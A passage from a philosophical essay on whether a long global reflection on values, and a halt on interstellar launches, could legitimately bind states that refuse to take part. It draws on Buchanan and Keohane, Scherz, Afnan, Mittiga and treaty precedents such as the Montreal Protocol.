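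Acceptance can still be indirect evidence of legitimacy when people know how an institution works, have heard its critics and could safely have said no. If people in very different countries kept supporting it under those conditions, it would be less likely to have a serious hidden fault. The same conditions would also make rejection more informative. If the religious state's people had heard the best case for the reflection, were free to accept it and still agreed with their clergy in rejecting it, the organisers could not blame ignorance or fear. They would have to show that the reflection could bind people who understood its premises and thought them false.

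## Whether the standard can bind those who reject its premises

People can have duties that they deny having. Someone who thinks all taxation is theft still ought to pay, if the government that taxes her has the right to rule. So a non-liberal state does not escape the reflection's rules merely by rejecting the premises behind it. But this point is not enough for Buchanan and Keohane, because they wanted the complex standard to persuade people who disagree about morality, not only to apply to them.

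Their article supplies most of an argument for binding such a state, although they never applied it to a reflection on values:

1. An institution that meets the complex standard has the right to rule within its domain.
2. People can accept the standard for moral reasons that are available from many standpoints.
3. The reflection could meet the standard.
4. Non-liberal states are within the reflection's domain.

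If all this is true, non-liberal states have content-independent reasons to comply with the reflection's rules, or at least not to interfere with them.

Suppose the reflection does meet the standard. The other claims are still open to serious objections.

### A standard for limited tasks

Buchanan and Keohane were writing about institutions that take on only a small part of what governments do. The World Trade Organization, for example, regulates trade but is not expected to decide what prosperity is for. Settling what is ultimately valuable is a larger task than most governments take on. An institution could meet every part of the standard and still have no right to rule on that question, because the standard does not determine how broad an institution's domain may be.

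The standard is also lenient because people disagree about justice and need to cooperate anyway, so they accept institutions that fall short of it. That reason does not apply to the reflection. Buchanan (2017), in *Reply to Talbott, Ackerly, Kelly, and Risse*, similarly thinks international human rights law is effective partly because it sets aside the most fundamental moral issues, at least provisionally, so that people can act together without first agreeing on a complete moral view. The reflection would reopen those issues. Someone might tolerate a flawed trade regulator because it leaves her deepest commitments alone, but she would have no such reason to tolerate a flawed authority over the commitments themselves.

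The organisers could reply that Buchanan and Keohane expect institutions' goals to change and think institutions can help shape what states want as well as help them get it. But a trade body that adds rules on child labour is still regulating trade. Moving from preventing a race to the stars to deciding what the stars should be used for would be a much larger change, and members' agreement to the first would not count as agreement to the second.

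The objection therefore succeeds against an institution that rules on values, but not against a body that only regulates launches, whose task would be about as narrow as a fisheries commission's. If such a body met the standard, it could have the right to rule on launches even if the separate deliberation on values had no right to rule on anything.

### What a believer would have to accept

Buchanan and Keohane think their standard requires fairly little moral agreement. People have to agree on the three substantive criteria, which cover basic rights, benefit and integrity. They also have to commit to inclusive, informed deliberation aimed at resolving, or at least reducing, their moral disagreements.

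The clergy who govern the religious test state could accept most of this on their own grounds. Their scripture may well forbid murder and fraud, and they already respect basic rights. They would find the commitment to deliberation much harder to accept, because it brings in assumptions that a state whose law rests on revelation might deny.

One assumption is that goals are open to revision. The clergy could accept this for a trade body, since they presumably don't believe that God has set trade policy. They could also let members revise the goals of a launch ban. But if everything in a deliberation about ultimate values is open to revision, so is the purpose of human life.

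The standard also presupposes that every individual has standing to take part in argument about an institution. Buchanan and Keohane connect this with equal regard for everyone's basic interests and respect for people as beings guided by reasons, values they openly assume rather than defend. The clergy, who already consult every community before making law, might agree that any farmer may complain about an inspector who damaged his field. But they would not agree that the farmer's opinion of scripture counts for as much as that of a scholar who has studied it for forty years.

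Finally, the clergy would have to accept that the consent of democracies has special weight and that their own refusal has no formal weight. They would find this unattractive however much goodwill they had toward the procedure. Asking people to endorse a test under which their answer never counted demands more of them than asking them to accept a ruling that went against them. The non-liberal democracy does not have this complaint, so only one of the two states that respect basic rights has a reason to reject the standard from the start.

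One of Buchanan and Keohane's reasons for rejecting global democracy also raises a problem for their own standard. They argue that people around the world share no normative framework within which they could deliberate about a common interest. If so, it is unclear why people would share enough to commit to worldwide deliberation about what institutions are for. Perhaps people need less agreement to deliberate together than to govern together. That is plausible when the subject is trade, but less so when the subject is values, because participants would have to deliberate without that shared framework.

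### Agreeing on procedure and not doctrine

A defender of the standard can answer that people can accept a procedure without giving up their creed. Buchanan thinks the founders of international human rights law were wise to seek agreement on norms without first agreeing on the grounds for them. A Muslim, a Marxist and a liberal can all accept a ban on torture while disagreeing about why torture is wrong.

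People can readily accept a mediator whose doctrine they reject when the dispute is about something other than that doctrine. In 1979 Argentina and Chile asked Pope John Paul II to mediate their dispute over islands near the Beagle Channel, and in 1984 they signed a treaty. An atheist in Santiago could accept that treaty without thinking that the Pope had special access to the truth. She could not so easily have accepted papal mediation over whether God exists, because treating the Pope as a suitable judge of that question already concedes much of the answer.

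A deliberation about ultimate ends assumes that people find out what is valuable by arguing with one another and being ready to change their minds. Clergy invited to take part may believe instead that people find it out from God, through a text and those trained to read it. If so, they disagree with the procedure for the same reason that they disagree with its likely conclusions.

The reply therefore works for rules about conduct, such as a launch ban, because the clergy could help write them without conceding anything about revelation. But they could not treat the search for ultimate values as a neutral procedure, even if every organiser believed it was one.

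### Every standard has premises

A rule that binds each state only by its own consent also rests on premises that some people have reason to reject. The clergy might call this rule the fair alternative, since it asks nobody to share anyone else's values. But it assumes that a government speaks for everyone in its territory, that one ruler's promise binds the next, and that Iceland and India have equal standing. The dictator's prisoners have reason to reject the first of these premises. A believer who holds that the faithful form a single community, which borders ought not to divide, has reason to reject all three.

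Having no rule also favours some people's values over others'. If no authority regulates the settlement of other solar systems, whoever arrives first takes what is there, which gives people who want to expand an advantage over those who would rather wait. A state that defends this arrangement is therefore defending one set of values about how to share the universe.

Some people's rejection of the complex standard's premises cannot be a decisive objection to it, because every rival would fail the same test. The clergy therefore cannot claim neutral ground, but this does not show that Buchanan and Keohane's premises are right. Some standards also require people to accept more than others do. A government can accept the rule of state consent if it believes only that it should keep its promises, which nearly every religious and secular tradition teaches in some form, whereas to accept the complex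 standard it has to believe that democracies have a special authority. If the aim is a standard that people can share, the second belief is a larger obstacle, even if it is true.

The obstacle would be smaller if the test counted the refusal of every state that respects basic rights, because the religious state could then accept a test in which its own answer mattered.

### Disagreement and uncertainty

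Karlsson Schaffer makes the more general charge that Buchanan and Keohane treat disagreement as if it were uncertainty. They usually mention the two together, and then propose remedies, such as better information, outside scrutiny and continuing deliberation, that all help people who lack knowledge. People who know what they want, and want different things, may be just as divided after such a process. Karlsson Schaffer compares the approach to looking for one's keys under the streetlight instead of in the dark where one dropped them. He adds that somebody eventually has to make a coercive collective decision, however long people have talked.

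The charge is partly unfair. Buchanan and Keohane say explicitly that people disagree, and they also give reasons for thinking that people are uncertain. Nobody yet knows what various global institutions can do, or how to divide the pursuit of justice between them and states, and experience could help to answer both questions. But as Karlsson Schaffer points out, they seem to assume that everyone wants global justice and is only unsure which institution should do what.

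His objection is stronger against a reflection on values than against the World Trade Organization. MacAskill thinks people today should be less sure of their moral views, but the clergy do not consider themselves uncertain.

Suppose, for example, that a question about the purpose of life has only two possible answers. The clergy are 99% sure of theirs, and everyone agrees that the reflection would reach the correct answer 90% of the time. An observer with no opinion would do well to follow the reflection, but the clergy would be giving up what they consider a 99% chance of being right for a 90% chance. Even if the reflection decided against them, they should still be about 92% sure that they were right, because on their starting assumptions the reflection was much more likely to be mistaken than they were.

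The organisers might answer that nobody should be 99% sure of anything that so many thoughtful people dispute. That may be good advice, but it depends on a view about how much weight to give other people's opinions, and the clergy can explain the dispute differently, for example by saying that pride keeps people from hearing God. The two sides would then disagree about what the dispute is evidence of, and more deliberation would not obviously resolve that.

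The charge applies less strongly to a launch ban. Governments are uncertain whether a race to other stars would lead to war, how quickly anyone could build a probe, and whether inspectors could detect it. Information would help with all three questions, and governments could act on it even if they disagreed about everything else.

Karlsson Schaffer would prefer to start from the philosopher Bernard Williams's "basic legitimation demand", under which those who hold political power must be able to justify it to each person subject to it. This does not give every subject a veto, because Williams did not require everyone to accept the justification, as Maffettone and Ulas (2019) explain in *Legitimacy, Metacoordination and Context-Dependence*. But the organisers would have to give the clergy a justification that could make sense to them. They could say that nobody can recall a probe once it has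 left and that the clergy's neighbours are afraid of what it might do, but they could hardly tell the clergy that they must comply because they are unsure of their own faith.

### What puts a state within the domain

Buchanan and Keohane say that people within an institution's domain must have reasons to support it, or at least not to interfere with it, but they do not explain what places someone within that domain. A state could enter the domain by joining the institution, but a state that refused to take part in the reflection has not joined.

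An institution cannot bind people just by addressing rules to them. If it could, the religious state could found its own council, make it as open and scrupulous as the organisers', address its rulings to all humanity and claim authority over the organisers, who would have the same claim over the council. Affecting people is not enough to bind them either, since an institution could then gain authority over more people by disrupting their lives. The fact that an institution affects people is a better reason to give them a say in it than to make them obey it.

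Buchanan and Keohane's example of a domain is the regulation of global trade, which suggests that a domain is defined by its subject rather than by a list of members. A state would enter it by doing what the institution coordinates. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 works roughly like this. Its twelve original signatories agreed to make appropriate efforts to see that no one acted in Antarctica against the treaty's principles, a commitment that covers people from countries that never signed. The signatories did not claim authority over what those countries did at home.

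On this reading, a state that builds an interstellar probe falls within the domain of a launch ban, whatever it thinks of the ban, while a state without rockets is closer to a bystander. Buchanan later distinguished the two positions more clearly than he and Keohane had. In his view, those to whom an institution addresses its directives should treat them as reasons to act, while for others it may be enough to leave the institution alone and treat its agents with respect. If the religious state had no space programme, it might be obliged to do little more than give inspectors safe passage and refuse to let other countries launch from its territory.

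A deliberation about what is valuable has no boundary of this kind. Everyone has values, so if the subject alone decided who was in the domain, everyone would be in it and nobody could leave. But people do not interfere with one another merely by having values, as they do when they race for the same star system. Organisers gain no authority over humanity by discussing the purpose of human life, just as a historian gains no authority over the French by writing about France.

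Even a very strong belief in sovereignty is compatible with a ban on launches to other solar systems. Buchanan thinks the core of Chinese opposition to the human rights movement is the view that how a state treats its own people is nobody else's business. That view gives a government no claim to other solar systems, where it has no people or borders.

### Imposing values by acting first

A state that launched probes during the reflection might say that it had never agreed to wait, but other states could reply that they had not agreed to live with the results. The launch would be irreversible, so it would settle a question that the others wanted to keep open. The state would be imposing a decision on them without their consent, which is what it accused the organisers of doing to it.

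This is the best reply, and it also applies to liberal states. If an American company filled the nearest star systems with settlements devoted to individual choice, the clergy would have the same complaint against it that others would have against the clergy.

The refusing state can answer that a ban on launches imposes values too. If the clergy came to believe that God wanted people to fill the heavens without delay, a ban would prevent them from doing what they considered their duty. But a launch would be the greater imposition, because nobody could undo it, whereas the clergy could still launch after the ban ended. This difference would disappear only if the delay itself were a sin or the ban never ended.

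This reply also doesn't fully support its intended conclusion. It gives a state a reason not to launch, which is that launching would be unfair to others. That reason comes from the merits of the act and would hold even if no institution existed. An institution's authority becomes relevant when states have to settle the details. Governments could all agree that nobody should close off everyone else's future and still disagree about whether a telescope sent past Pluto counts, how large a probe may be, and when the waiting should end. They need a shared answer to such questions more than they need the best one. A body that met the complex standard could supply that answer, and a state would then have a content-independent reason to follow the body's definition even if its own was slightly better.

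The reply also does not cover some irreversible acts. A government might use AI to make its own country's laws impossible to change. Foreigners would lose little, but the country's future generations could no longer choose their laws. Saying that the government wronged them assumes that individuals have a claim to reconsider the order they were born into, which the clergy deny when the order comes from God. The organisers may be right to assume it, but they could not present it as a demand to leave other people alone.

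### Settling the criteria together

So far the complex standard has been something that philosophers propose and states accept or reject. Buchanan's metacoordination view, set out in *The Heart of Human Rights* (2013), gives everyone else a larger role. On this view, before an institution can coordinate people's behaviour, they have to agree on what it must be like to deserve their support, and reaching that agreement is itself a coordination problem.

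Buchanan gives two more reasons against relying on force or self-interest. An institution that ruled by threats alone would need a dangerous amount of power, and many of the goods that institutions provide require people to restrain their self-interest. Buchanan's view also covers bodies that issue recommendations rather than rule, so it would apply to a reflection that only published its findings.

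Maffettone and Ulas broadly accept the view and take it further than Buchanan does. If the criteria come from a social process, they argue, no definite criteria exist until people have gone through it. Philosophers can help design a defensible process but cannot announce the result. On this account, the complex standard is a proposal for people to consider, and nobody can yet say that a reflection meeting it would have the right to rule.

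Critics object that Buchanan leaves open who takes part in the process, which might be individuals, governments, campaign groups or some mixture. They add that people could favour families or a ruling class, or even think God is the only proper participant, which is close to what the clergy believe. The choice of participants largely determines the standard. Democratic governments meeting alone would probably agree to count only the consent of democracies, while religious communities meeting as communities probably would not.

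Maffettone and Ulas also find that Buchanan does not specify the moral limits of the process. A demanding view, which they take from the philosopher Rainer Forst, would require participants to treat one another as equals, offer only moral reasons and aim for consensus. A less demanding view would let participants appeal to tradition and would require only general acquiescence. Requiring consensus would give the religious state the veto that Buchanan and Keohane wanted to avoid. If acquiescence were enough, others might settle the criteria over the state's open objection.

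Maffettone and Ulas set two fixed limits and let the rest depend on circumstances. No institution may systematically violate basic human rights, and people's acceptance of an institution does not count if the institution gained it by manipulating them. Beyond that, an emergency can justify a much simpler process. During the SARS epidemic in 2003, the World Health Organization issued travel warnings without a mandate and publicly criticised governments that ignored its guidance. Governments went along with this, and in 2005 they formally gave it such powers. Maffettone and Ulas think the governments' acceptance at the time was enough, because nearly everyone recognised the danger. They do not think the same could happen with climate change while people still dispute how serious it is. A race to other stars would probably resemble climate change in this respect, at least until someone had a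 probe ready.

It also matters whether an institution already exists. Maffettone and Ulas argue that every country joining the euro should have held a referendum first, but that referendums on leaving would be a mistake now, because a country that left could ruin its banks. People often lose little if they fail to agree on an institution that does not yet exist. The reflection does not exist, so by this reasoning its organisers should seek agreement widely, including from the religious state, and accept that they may not get it. If people failed to agree on a forum, they could go on arguing about values as they do now, but a failure to agree on a halt might do far more harm.

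Maffettone and Ulas admit that this gives founders a reason to skip the difficult negotiations and make themselves indispensable. The organisers of a reflection could do so by tying it to something governments cannot do without, such as access to the best AI models. Governments might then go along with the reflection because they had no choice, and it would be hard to tell whether they thought it deserved their support.

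People who take no interest in an institution are left out by default when the criteria for its legitimacy are settled. Most of the world has no view about the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, so Maffettone and Ulas accept that governments, experts and a few activists will settle its criteria for everyone else. The organisers could not exclude the clergy for lack of interest, since a government that refuses the reflection cares about it. They should also be slow to exclude the dictator's subjects, who may be silent only because censorship has kept them from hearing about it.

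The metacoordination view therefore gives the religious state a better claim to help write the criteria than the complex standard does. But the metacoordination view doesn't settle what follows if the state takes part, argues its case and still rejects what the others agree on.

### Competition, neutrality and dialogue

Afnan asks whether anyone may impose international rules on a world population with deeply different moral outlooks. He requires an answer to be rich enough to deal with problems that cross borders and to respect the diversity of people's views. A doctrine of sovereignty under which Brazil may do as it likes with the Amazon fails the first requirement. He examines three routes to a set of values that could meet both.

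In the route Afnan calls competition, systems of thought contend until the best one wins and becomes the basis for everyone's rules. David Held and Kok-Chor Tan defend a worldwide liberalism of this sort, based on personal autonomy, and point out that it tolerates many ways of life. Afnan replies that it allows diversity within the rules but not in how they are made. Tan, for example, thinks that Islam and Confucianism are compatible with liberalism because people can liberalise them. This makes liberalism the standard for judging other traditions without subjecting it to theirs.

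Supporters could argue that liberalism has won because most people hold it, but surveys in which people say they value freedom do not show that they accept a particular theory of autonomy. Supporters could also argue that liberalism is simply the best theory, but Afnan thinks a public justification was needed precisely because people disagree about which theory is best. A theory from outside the West can be parochial too, and he makes the same complaint about Zhao Tingyang's version of *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), a Chinese rival that treats the whole world as a single political unit.

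MacAskill pictures a deliberation in which better arguments win out over time, which looks much like competition. If it is competition, the religious state can raise Afnan's objection against it too.

Neutrality avoids the contest by keeping controversial doctrines out of public justification. Afnan finds that theories of this kind are either too thick, because a theory with enough content to settle most global problems turns out to be liberalism again, or too thin to settle them. John Rawls's version, for example, gives grounds for condemning a blockade that starves people, but no basis for judging a country that devalues its currency for domestic reasons and puts foreigners out of work. A neutral standard could instead use only the values that people everywhere already share, but Afnan expects there to be very few.

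A short list of shared values might still be enough to support a launch ban. Afnan rejects neutrality because he wants values that can guide decisions on trade, taxes and the environment. A ban needs only one or two reasons that nearly everyone shares, such as the wish to avoid a war and to keep others from taking everything first. His argument shows that the reflection could not run on neutral values, but it doesn't rule out basing a launch ban on them.

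Afnan favours a dialogue on two levels. People would first deliberate about which values they may appeal to when they justify global rules, and would then use those values to argue about the rules. An assembly of ordinary people, representative of the world's population, would consider candidate values. Philosophical and religious traditions would also contribute, because a count of individual preferences is less neutral than it looks. Colonial governments affected what people now prefer by suppressing languages and the ideas that went with them. Surveys are also slanted. The World Values Survey, for example, asks whether religion is always right when it conflicts with science, a question that reflects Europe's history more than that of many other places. Afnan suggests oneness as an example of a value that might come out of the dialogue. This is roughly the idea that people are bound up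 with one another and with the rest of the world, and it has connections to neo-Confucian, Buddhist and North American Indigenous thought.

This may seem to lead to a regress, since people would need rules for deliberating about rules. Afnan answers that both levels can run at once, much as scholars debate the principles of public argument while citizens argue. He also addresses the worry that a citizens' assembly is itself a Western idea. He agrees with the political theorist John Dryzek and his colleagues that practically every political culture has some form of deliberation. The religious state's consultations are an example. Its clergy could enter their theology as a tradition in its own right, which is more than the complex standard offers them, but they would still have to submit it to an assembly that might reject it.

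### A state that declines the dialogue

Dialogue is supposed to make rules legitimate because the people who live under the rules helped to find the values behind them. A state that stays away has not helped, so it is hard to see how the dialogue could give the rules authority over that state.

The government does not own its religious tradition, so scholars of the same faith in other countries could present it, and might do so more freely. But the clergy could fairly say that these scholars did not speak for them, and the organisers would be tempted to invite those they found most agreeable.

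Afnan makes an argument about opting out of statehood, not dialogue. If the people of China or the United States somehow gave up being a state and announced that rules on carbon emissions no longer applied to them, others would rightly think they were shirking. A community that damages the environment cannot excuse itself to those it harms by citing a different philosophy of nature. This argument is persuasive, and it also applies to a state that launches probes. But the obligation comes from the harm to others and would exist even if no dialogue had taken place. The argument does not apply where a state's choices have little effect on anyone outside it, as when its people worship in their own way and decline to discuss the matter.

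The dialogue does affect what the absent state can fairly complain about. A villager who ignores every invitation to a meeting about a new road cannot complain that nobody asked her opinion, though she can still complain that the road runs through her garden. Likewise, a government that chose not to help draft a launch ban has a weaker complaint about how others drafted it, but keeps any complaint it has about what the ban does.

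Even the weaker point holds only if the state could have accepted the invitation. If the clergy had to declare on entry that revelation was one perspective among many, their absence would show only that they took their own beliefs seriously.

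## What the reflection could ask of a state that refuses

A state that refuses the reflection might have to respect a ban on interstellar launches but be free to ignore an order to rewrite its family law, because these are very different uses of power. Asking how much power each of the four demands involves, and whether the organisers could justify that much, is therefore more useful than asking whether the reflection as a whole is binding.

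### Standards that rise with power

In *Tying Legitimacy to Political Power*, Scherz argues that the more political power an institution has, the more it must do to be legitimate. She defines political power as the authority to set rules, apply them and sometimes enforce them. This power can threaten people's autonomy by narrowing their choices and by reducing their control over the rules they live under. Scherz thinks minimal standards, which she says include Buchanan and Keohane's, do not address people's worries about powerful institutions. Fully democratic standards are too demanding, because hardly any international institution could meet them.

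She measures power by how many subjects an institution makes rules about, how much those subjects matter to people's lives, whether the rules apply directly or only after states adopt them, and what effects the rules have in practice. The International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates technical matters, has low power because it is at or near the minimum on all four. The European Union has high power because its law covers a great deal and people can rely on it directly in court. Most institutions fall between these two. Each higher level of power adds requirements to those of the level below.

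| Power | Human rights | Accountability | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Do not violate them | Ongoing consent of democratic states | None required |
| Medium | Make sure the institution's own rules do not undermine them | A way for people to contest the rules | Consultation |
| High | Protect people from violations by others | Representation through democratic states | A part in decisions for individuals and states |

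Every institution must also provide a comparative benefit and be open to outside scrutiny.

On this scale, an invitation to take part involves the least power. A halt to irreversible acts involves more, because it would determine when anyone could leave the solar system, but the amount is only medium if the halt covers just launches and governments carry it out. Opening a country up involves more still, because it affects religion and speech, and because tools that get around censorship reach people without their government's agreement. Carrying out the conclusions could involve the most power. Nobody knows in advance what they will be, so an institution entitled to have them carried out could make rules about anything.

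Scherz judges institutions by the power they have in practice, regardless of what is written in their documents. If refusing a rule would leave a state so much worse off that it has almost no choice, she counts the rule as applying directly, even if the state formally has to adopt it first. Suppose the organisers called participation voluntary but gave the best AI models only to states that attended. On Scherz's scale, even the mildest demand could then require as much justification as a European Union law.

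Scherz's proposal is least developed on how high-power institutions should treat non-democratic members, which is the question that matters most for the test states. She recommends that these institutions be voluntary associations of democratic states. For non-democratic members, she specifies only that the institution must not undermine the conditions for democratic decisions inside them. The religious state would therefore have no clear say over the institutions with the most power over it. Scherz also requires high-power institutions to enforce human rights where their members fail to. A launch agency with severe penalties might then have to police the dictator's prisons, which would give it still more power. But she allows an institution's purpose to modify the requirements, and a launch agency seems a good case for doing so.

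Buchanan and Keohane also vary what they expect of institutions, but according to the value of the benefits and the lack of acceptable alternatives. A launch ban might prevent a disaster, which is a reason to be lenient, but it would also involve considerable power, which is a reason to be strict. These considerations are compatible if the benefit affects how strong a reason a state has to comply, and the power affects how much the organisers must do before asking it to. Inviting a state to take part requires little of the organisers, but the state has only a weak reason to accept, because declining does others little harm. Asking for a halt requires more of the organisers, and the state has a much stronger reason to comply.

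### The four demands and the three test states

The table assumes the organisers have met both the complex standard and Scherz's requirements for the power they are using. "Supported" means the complex standard gives the state a reason to comply even though it refuses. "Silent" means the standard does not settle the matter, and "contested" means the answer depends on a premise the state has grounds to reject.

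| Demand | Non-liberal democracy | Consultative religious state | Dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold off from acts that close options for everyone | Supported, unless many other democracies also refuse | Supported, though its refusal should count | Supported |
| Take part | Silent | Silent on attending, contested on reopening ultimate ends | Silent |
| Let in information and let people speak | Mostly met already | Contested beyond basic safety | Contested beyond basic safety |
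| Carry out conclusions about the good at home | Contested | Contested | Contested |

The reflection has the strongest case for asking all three states to hold off on launches. One launch could end the wait for everyone, and a government can keep its rockets on the ground without changing its beliefs. If the non-liberal democracy alone refused, its refusal would count against the ban but not defeat it. If half the world's democracies joined it, the organisers could no longer presume democratic consent. The religious state's refusal should count too, for the reasons given earlier, provided the clergy object to the ban itself and not just to the search for ultimate values.

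The dictator's refusal does not carry that weight. He has reason to hold off because a launch would close options for everyone it affects, including the people he rules. This reason would not rule out using AI to make his country's constitution unchangeable, since that would mostly affect his people's descendants.

No state has a duty to the others to attend, so the organisers can keep inviting the religious state and tell everyone that it declined, but they cannot treat its absence as an offence. A delegation from the dictatorship might be worse than none, because its members would repeat what the ruler told them to say, and other participants might mistake this for what his people think.

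Opening up would change little in the non-liberal democracy. In the religious state, nobody should face violence for talking to the organisers, but the clergy might still block foreign broadcasts that attack the faith. The organisers could call this wrong only by appealing to a right of free expression that goes beyond the least controversial rights. The dictator's killings are wrong whether or not anyone is reflecting, so the organisers can condemn them without claiming any authority. His censorship involves the same contested right as the clergy's, but he would struggle to argue convincingly that his people don't want to hear from foreigners when he imprisons those who say they do.

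The case for binding a state that refuses is weakest for conclusions about how to live, even in the non-liberal democracy, because countries do not need to coordinate on them. A plan for dividing up the galaxies would need coordination, and it could bind states if the plan itself met the legitimacy standard.

A conclusion can also concern harm inside a country. Suppose the participants found strong evidence that digital minds can suffer, and the religious state was running millions of them in painful conditions. If the finding were true, the state would have been wronging those minds since before the reflection began. The organisers would have given the state evidence, which should persuade the clergy to the extent that it is good, whoever supplied it.

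### What the organisers may do about a refusal

In Buchanan and Keohane's weak sense of the right to rule, the right to ban launches includes some right to penalise states that break the ban, but not a right to use force. Many penalties short of force remain possible.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, shows how members can put pressure on states that never joined. Members agreed not to trade the chemicals it controls with non-members, but exempted any country that kept to the treaty's limits and reported its data. The penalty covered only trade related to the treaty's subject and depended on what a country did, not on whether it had signed. Under a similar rule for launches, members would refuse to sell rocket engines to any state that was preparing an interstellar probe. The religious state would lose nothing by declining to sign, as long as it didn't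 prepare a probe.

The World Trade Organization limits penalties in another way. A member that wins a dispute may withdraw trade concessions from the loser, but only up to the value of the harm. This rule would be harder to copy, since a state's refusal might lead to the loss of a galaxy, and nobody knows how to value that. The organisers might agree on a maximum penalty beforehand, so that they don't set it in anger. They would also have a reason to keep it modest, because on Scherz's account a penalty that left states no real choice would raise the legitimacy standard the organisers had to meet.

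They should also find out why a state is complying badly before they punish it. Macdonald argues in *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy* that people express political judgements through votes and speeches, but also through behaviour such as evading rules, stalling and pretending to comply. If officials in the religious state kept delaying inspections, they might be hiding a probe, or they might think the inspectors were insulting local custom. The second possibility matters more there than in a democracy, because the state's formal refusal has no weight under the complex standard.

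Penalties can work only before a launch, because no fine can bring back a probe. Members would therefore have to act against preparations, sometimes on uncertain evidence. Even then, a ruler who expected to gain thousands of galaxies might accept any loss of trade. Members could offer him a guaranteed share of later settlement, but he might think he could get more by launching.

Stopping him by force would need a separate justification. International law lets states use force in self-defence against an armed attack, or when the Security Council authorises it. A probe on its way to an empty star system attacks nobody. If it carried weapons, or machines that could multiply and return, other states would have a much stronger claim to self-defence. That claim would not depend on the reflection, though a trustworthy launch agency could help establish that the danger was real. Without such a danger,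 the ban's legitimacy would not entitle anyone to bomb the launch site, and a determined state might succeed in breaking the ban.

### Whether extreme stakes create authority

Some people would find that result unacceptable when the whole future is at stake. They could draw on *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (Mittiga 2021), which distinguishes two levels of legitimacy. Foundational legitimacy depends on whether a government can keep its people safe, now and in the future. Contingent legitimacy depends on whether it uses its power acceptably, which today usually means respecting rights and holding elections. Governments can normally do both, but when they cannot, Mittiga gives priority to safety, because people have to survive before they can live well. He points out that even liberal democracies restricted movement and delayed elections during the COVID-19 pandemic,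 and he thinks climate change may justify authoritarian measures too.

Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, consider whether this argument extends to the very distant future. They cite an estimate that puts the expected number of future people at a hundred trillion, even if humanity never leaves Earth. Estimates that allow for space settlement and digital minds are far higher. If a pandemic can justify a curfew, the possible loss of all those lives might seem to justify ruling states without their consent.

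Schmidt and Barrett give reasons for doubt. Many theorists accept that a state can lose its legitimacy by acting very badly, but few think it can become legitimate by doing enough good. A charity that cures a disease does not gain the right to tax the people it cured. A government that declared a permanent emergency might also lock in bad values or make itself impossible to remove. This danger would be especially awkward for a reflection lasting centuries, since its purpose is to prevent such entrenchment.

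Lazar and Wallace (2025), in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, reply to Mittiga that emergency powers suit only dangers that are sudden and temporary as well as urgent. When a danger develops more slowly, legislatures have time to make laws. Lazar and Wallace argue that people who still want emergency powers in such cases believe democracies will choose not to act, even though they could. They also expect rulers with concentrated power to protect their position by controlling information and silencing even their supporters, so that they no longer hear about their own mistakes.

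Mittiga (2025), in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, answers with the example of an asteroid that will probably hit the Earth by the end of the century unless people start decades of work now. It seems absurd to deny that this is an emergency, even though the danger is neither sudden nor brief. He is right about the asteroid, and a race to settle the galaxy would be a similar case if it was likely to cause a war, since nearly everyone wants to avoid that. The comparison would fail if the fear was that the galaxy would fill with people living by the wrong values, because the parties disagree about which values are wrong.

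Mittiga argues that emergency measures must be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success, and go no further than the danger requires. He suggests they could also need regular renewal, as a Roman dictator's powers did, and he denies that good climate policy alone could make a fully authoritarian regime legitimate. But almost any measure looks proportionate when the stakes are astronomical. On the estimate of a hundred trillion future people, cutting the risk of losing them all by one in a million would save a hundred million lives in expectation.

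His argument also concerns governments that protect their own citizens, and he leaves open how legitimacy relates to the duty to obey. So even if he is right about what a government may do in an emergency, it does not follow that a foreign state has to obey the organisers of a reflection. The clergy keep their people safe, so on his account they have foundational legitimacy.

The clergy could use the same argument against the organisers. If they believe that the reflection will lead billions of people to eternal ruin, they see more at stake than any estimate of future lives implies. If high stakes created authority, the clergy would have at least as good a claim to rule the organisers. The organisers would answer that the clergy are wrong about eternity, and they may be right, but the organisers' authority would then depend on winning a debate that the reflection is supposed to hold.

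Schmidt and Barrett also discuss John Halstead's view that nearly all major theories of democracy let good outcomes outweigh fair procedures when the stakes are high enough. This might justify breaking a rule in an extreme case, but it would not give anyone a right to rule, just as a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard may be acting rightly but does not become its owner.

The stakes do support a more limited emergency power. If inspectors found a dangerous probe days from launch, a launch agency might fairly order a stop first and justify it afterwards. Lazar and Wallace describe emergency powers in constitutional democracies similarly, with legislatures and courts reviewing what the executive has done. A mistaken stop would delay the state's launch, and the agency could reverse it. This argument would not justify the organisers in imposing conclusions about how to live, because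 those are never that urgent.

### Terms that could narrow the dispute

The organisers could apply the halt to every state able to launch and put the heavier demands in a separate treaty that binds only the states that join it. This would suit a state like the one in the earlier numerical example, which wanted the halt but not the full reflection. People in closed countries would lose the most. The dictator would not sign a treaty that required him to let his subjects speak, so the deliberation would include little from them and have a weaker claim to represent humanity.

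Allowing reservations, which let a state join a treaty while exempting itself from parts of it, would bring in more governments. Saudi Arabia joined the UN convention on women's rights in 2000 but declared that it would not observe any terms that conflicted with Islamic law. Several European governments objected that such a broad reservation left its commitments unclear. International law prohibits reservations that defeat a treaty's purpose, though states often disagree about which ones do. The religious state could sign a launch ban while declaring that it does not regard revelation as open to revision. This declaration would not weaken the ban, but a reservation exempting any launch that God commands would make the state's signature worthless.

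Fixed end dates would reassure states that fear a permanent regime. Writing for Forethought, MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people renew them, perhaps every 20 years or after a set amount of computation. Counting computation makes sense if AI systems can do a century's thinking in a few months. He cites Intelsat, the international satellite network, which began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements took effect four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, but the Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival network with its allies.

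An end date would also let states build probes during the ban and launch them as soon as it expired, unless the ban covered construction too. A powerful state could threaten to block renewal until it got something in return. A fixed term can also become permanent. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, although some states without such weapons had wanted to keep the leverage that further renewals would give them. A religious state that accepted a 20-year term would want to know who could make it permanent.

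MacAskill also suggests agreements that take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments might readily sign while the restriction still seemed remote. But they could later dispute the measurement, and if growth were very fast, the economy might pass the threshold before inspectors were ready.

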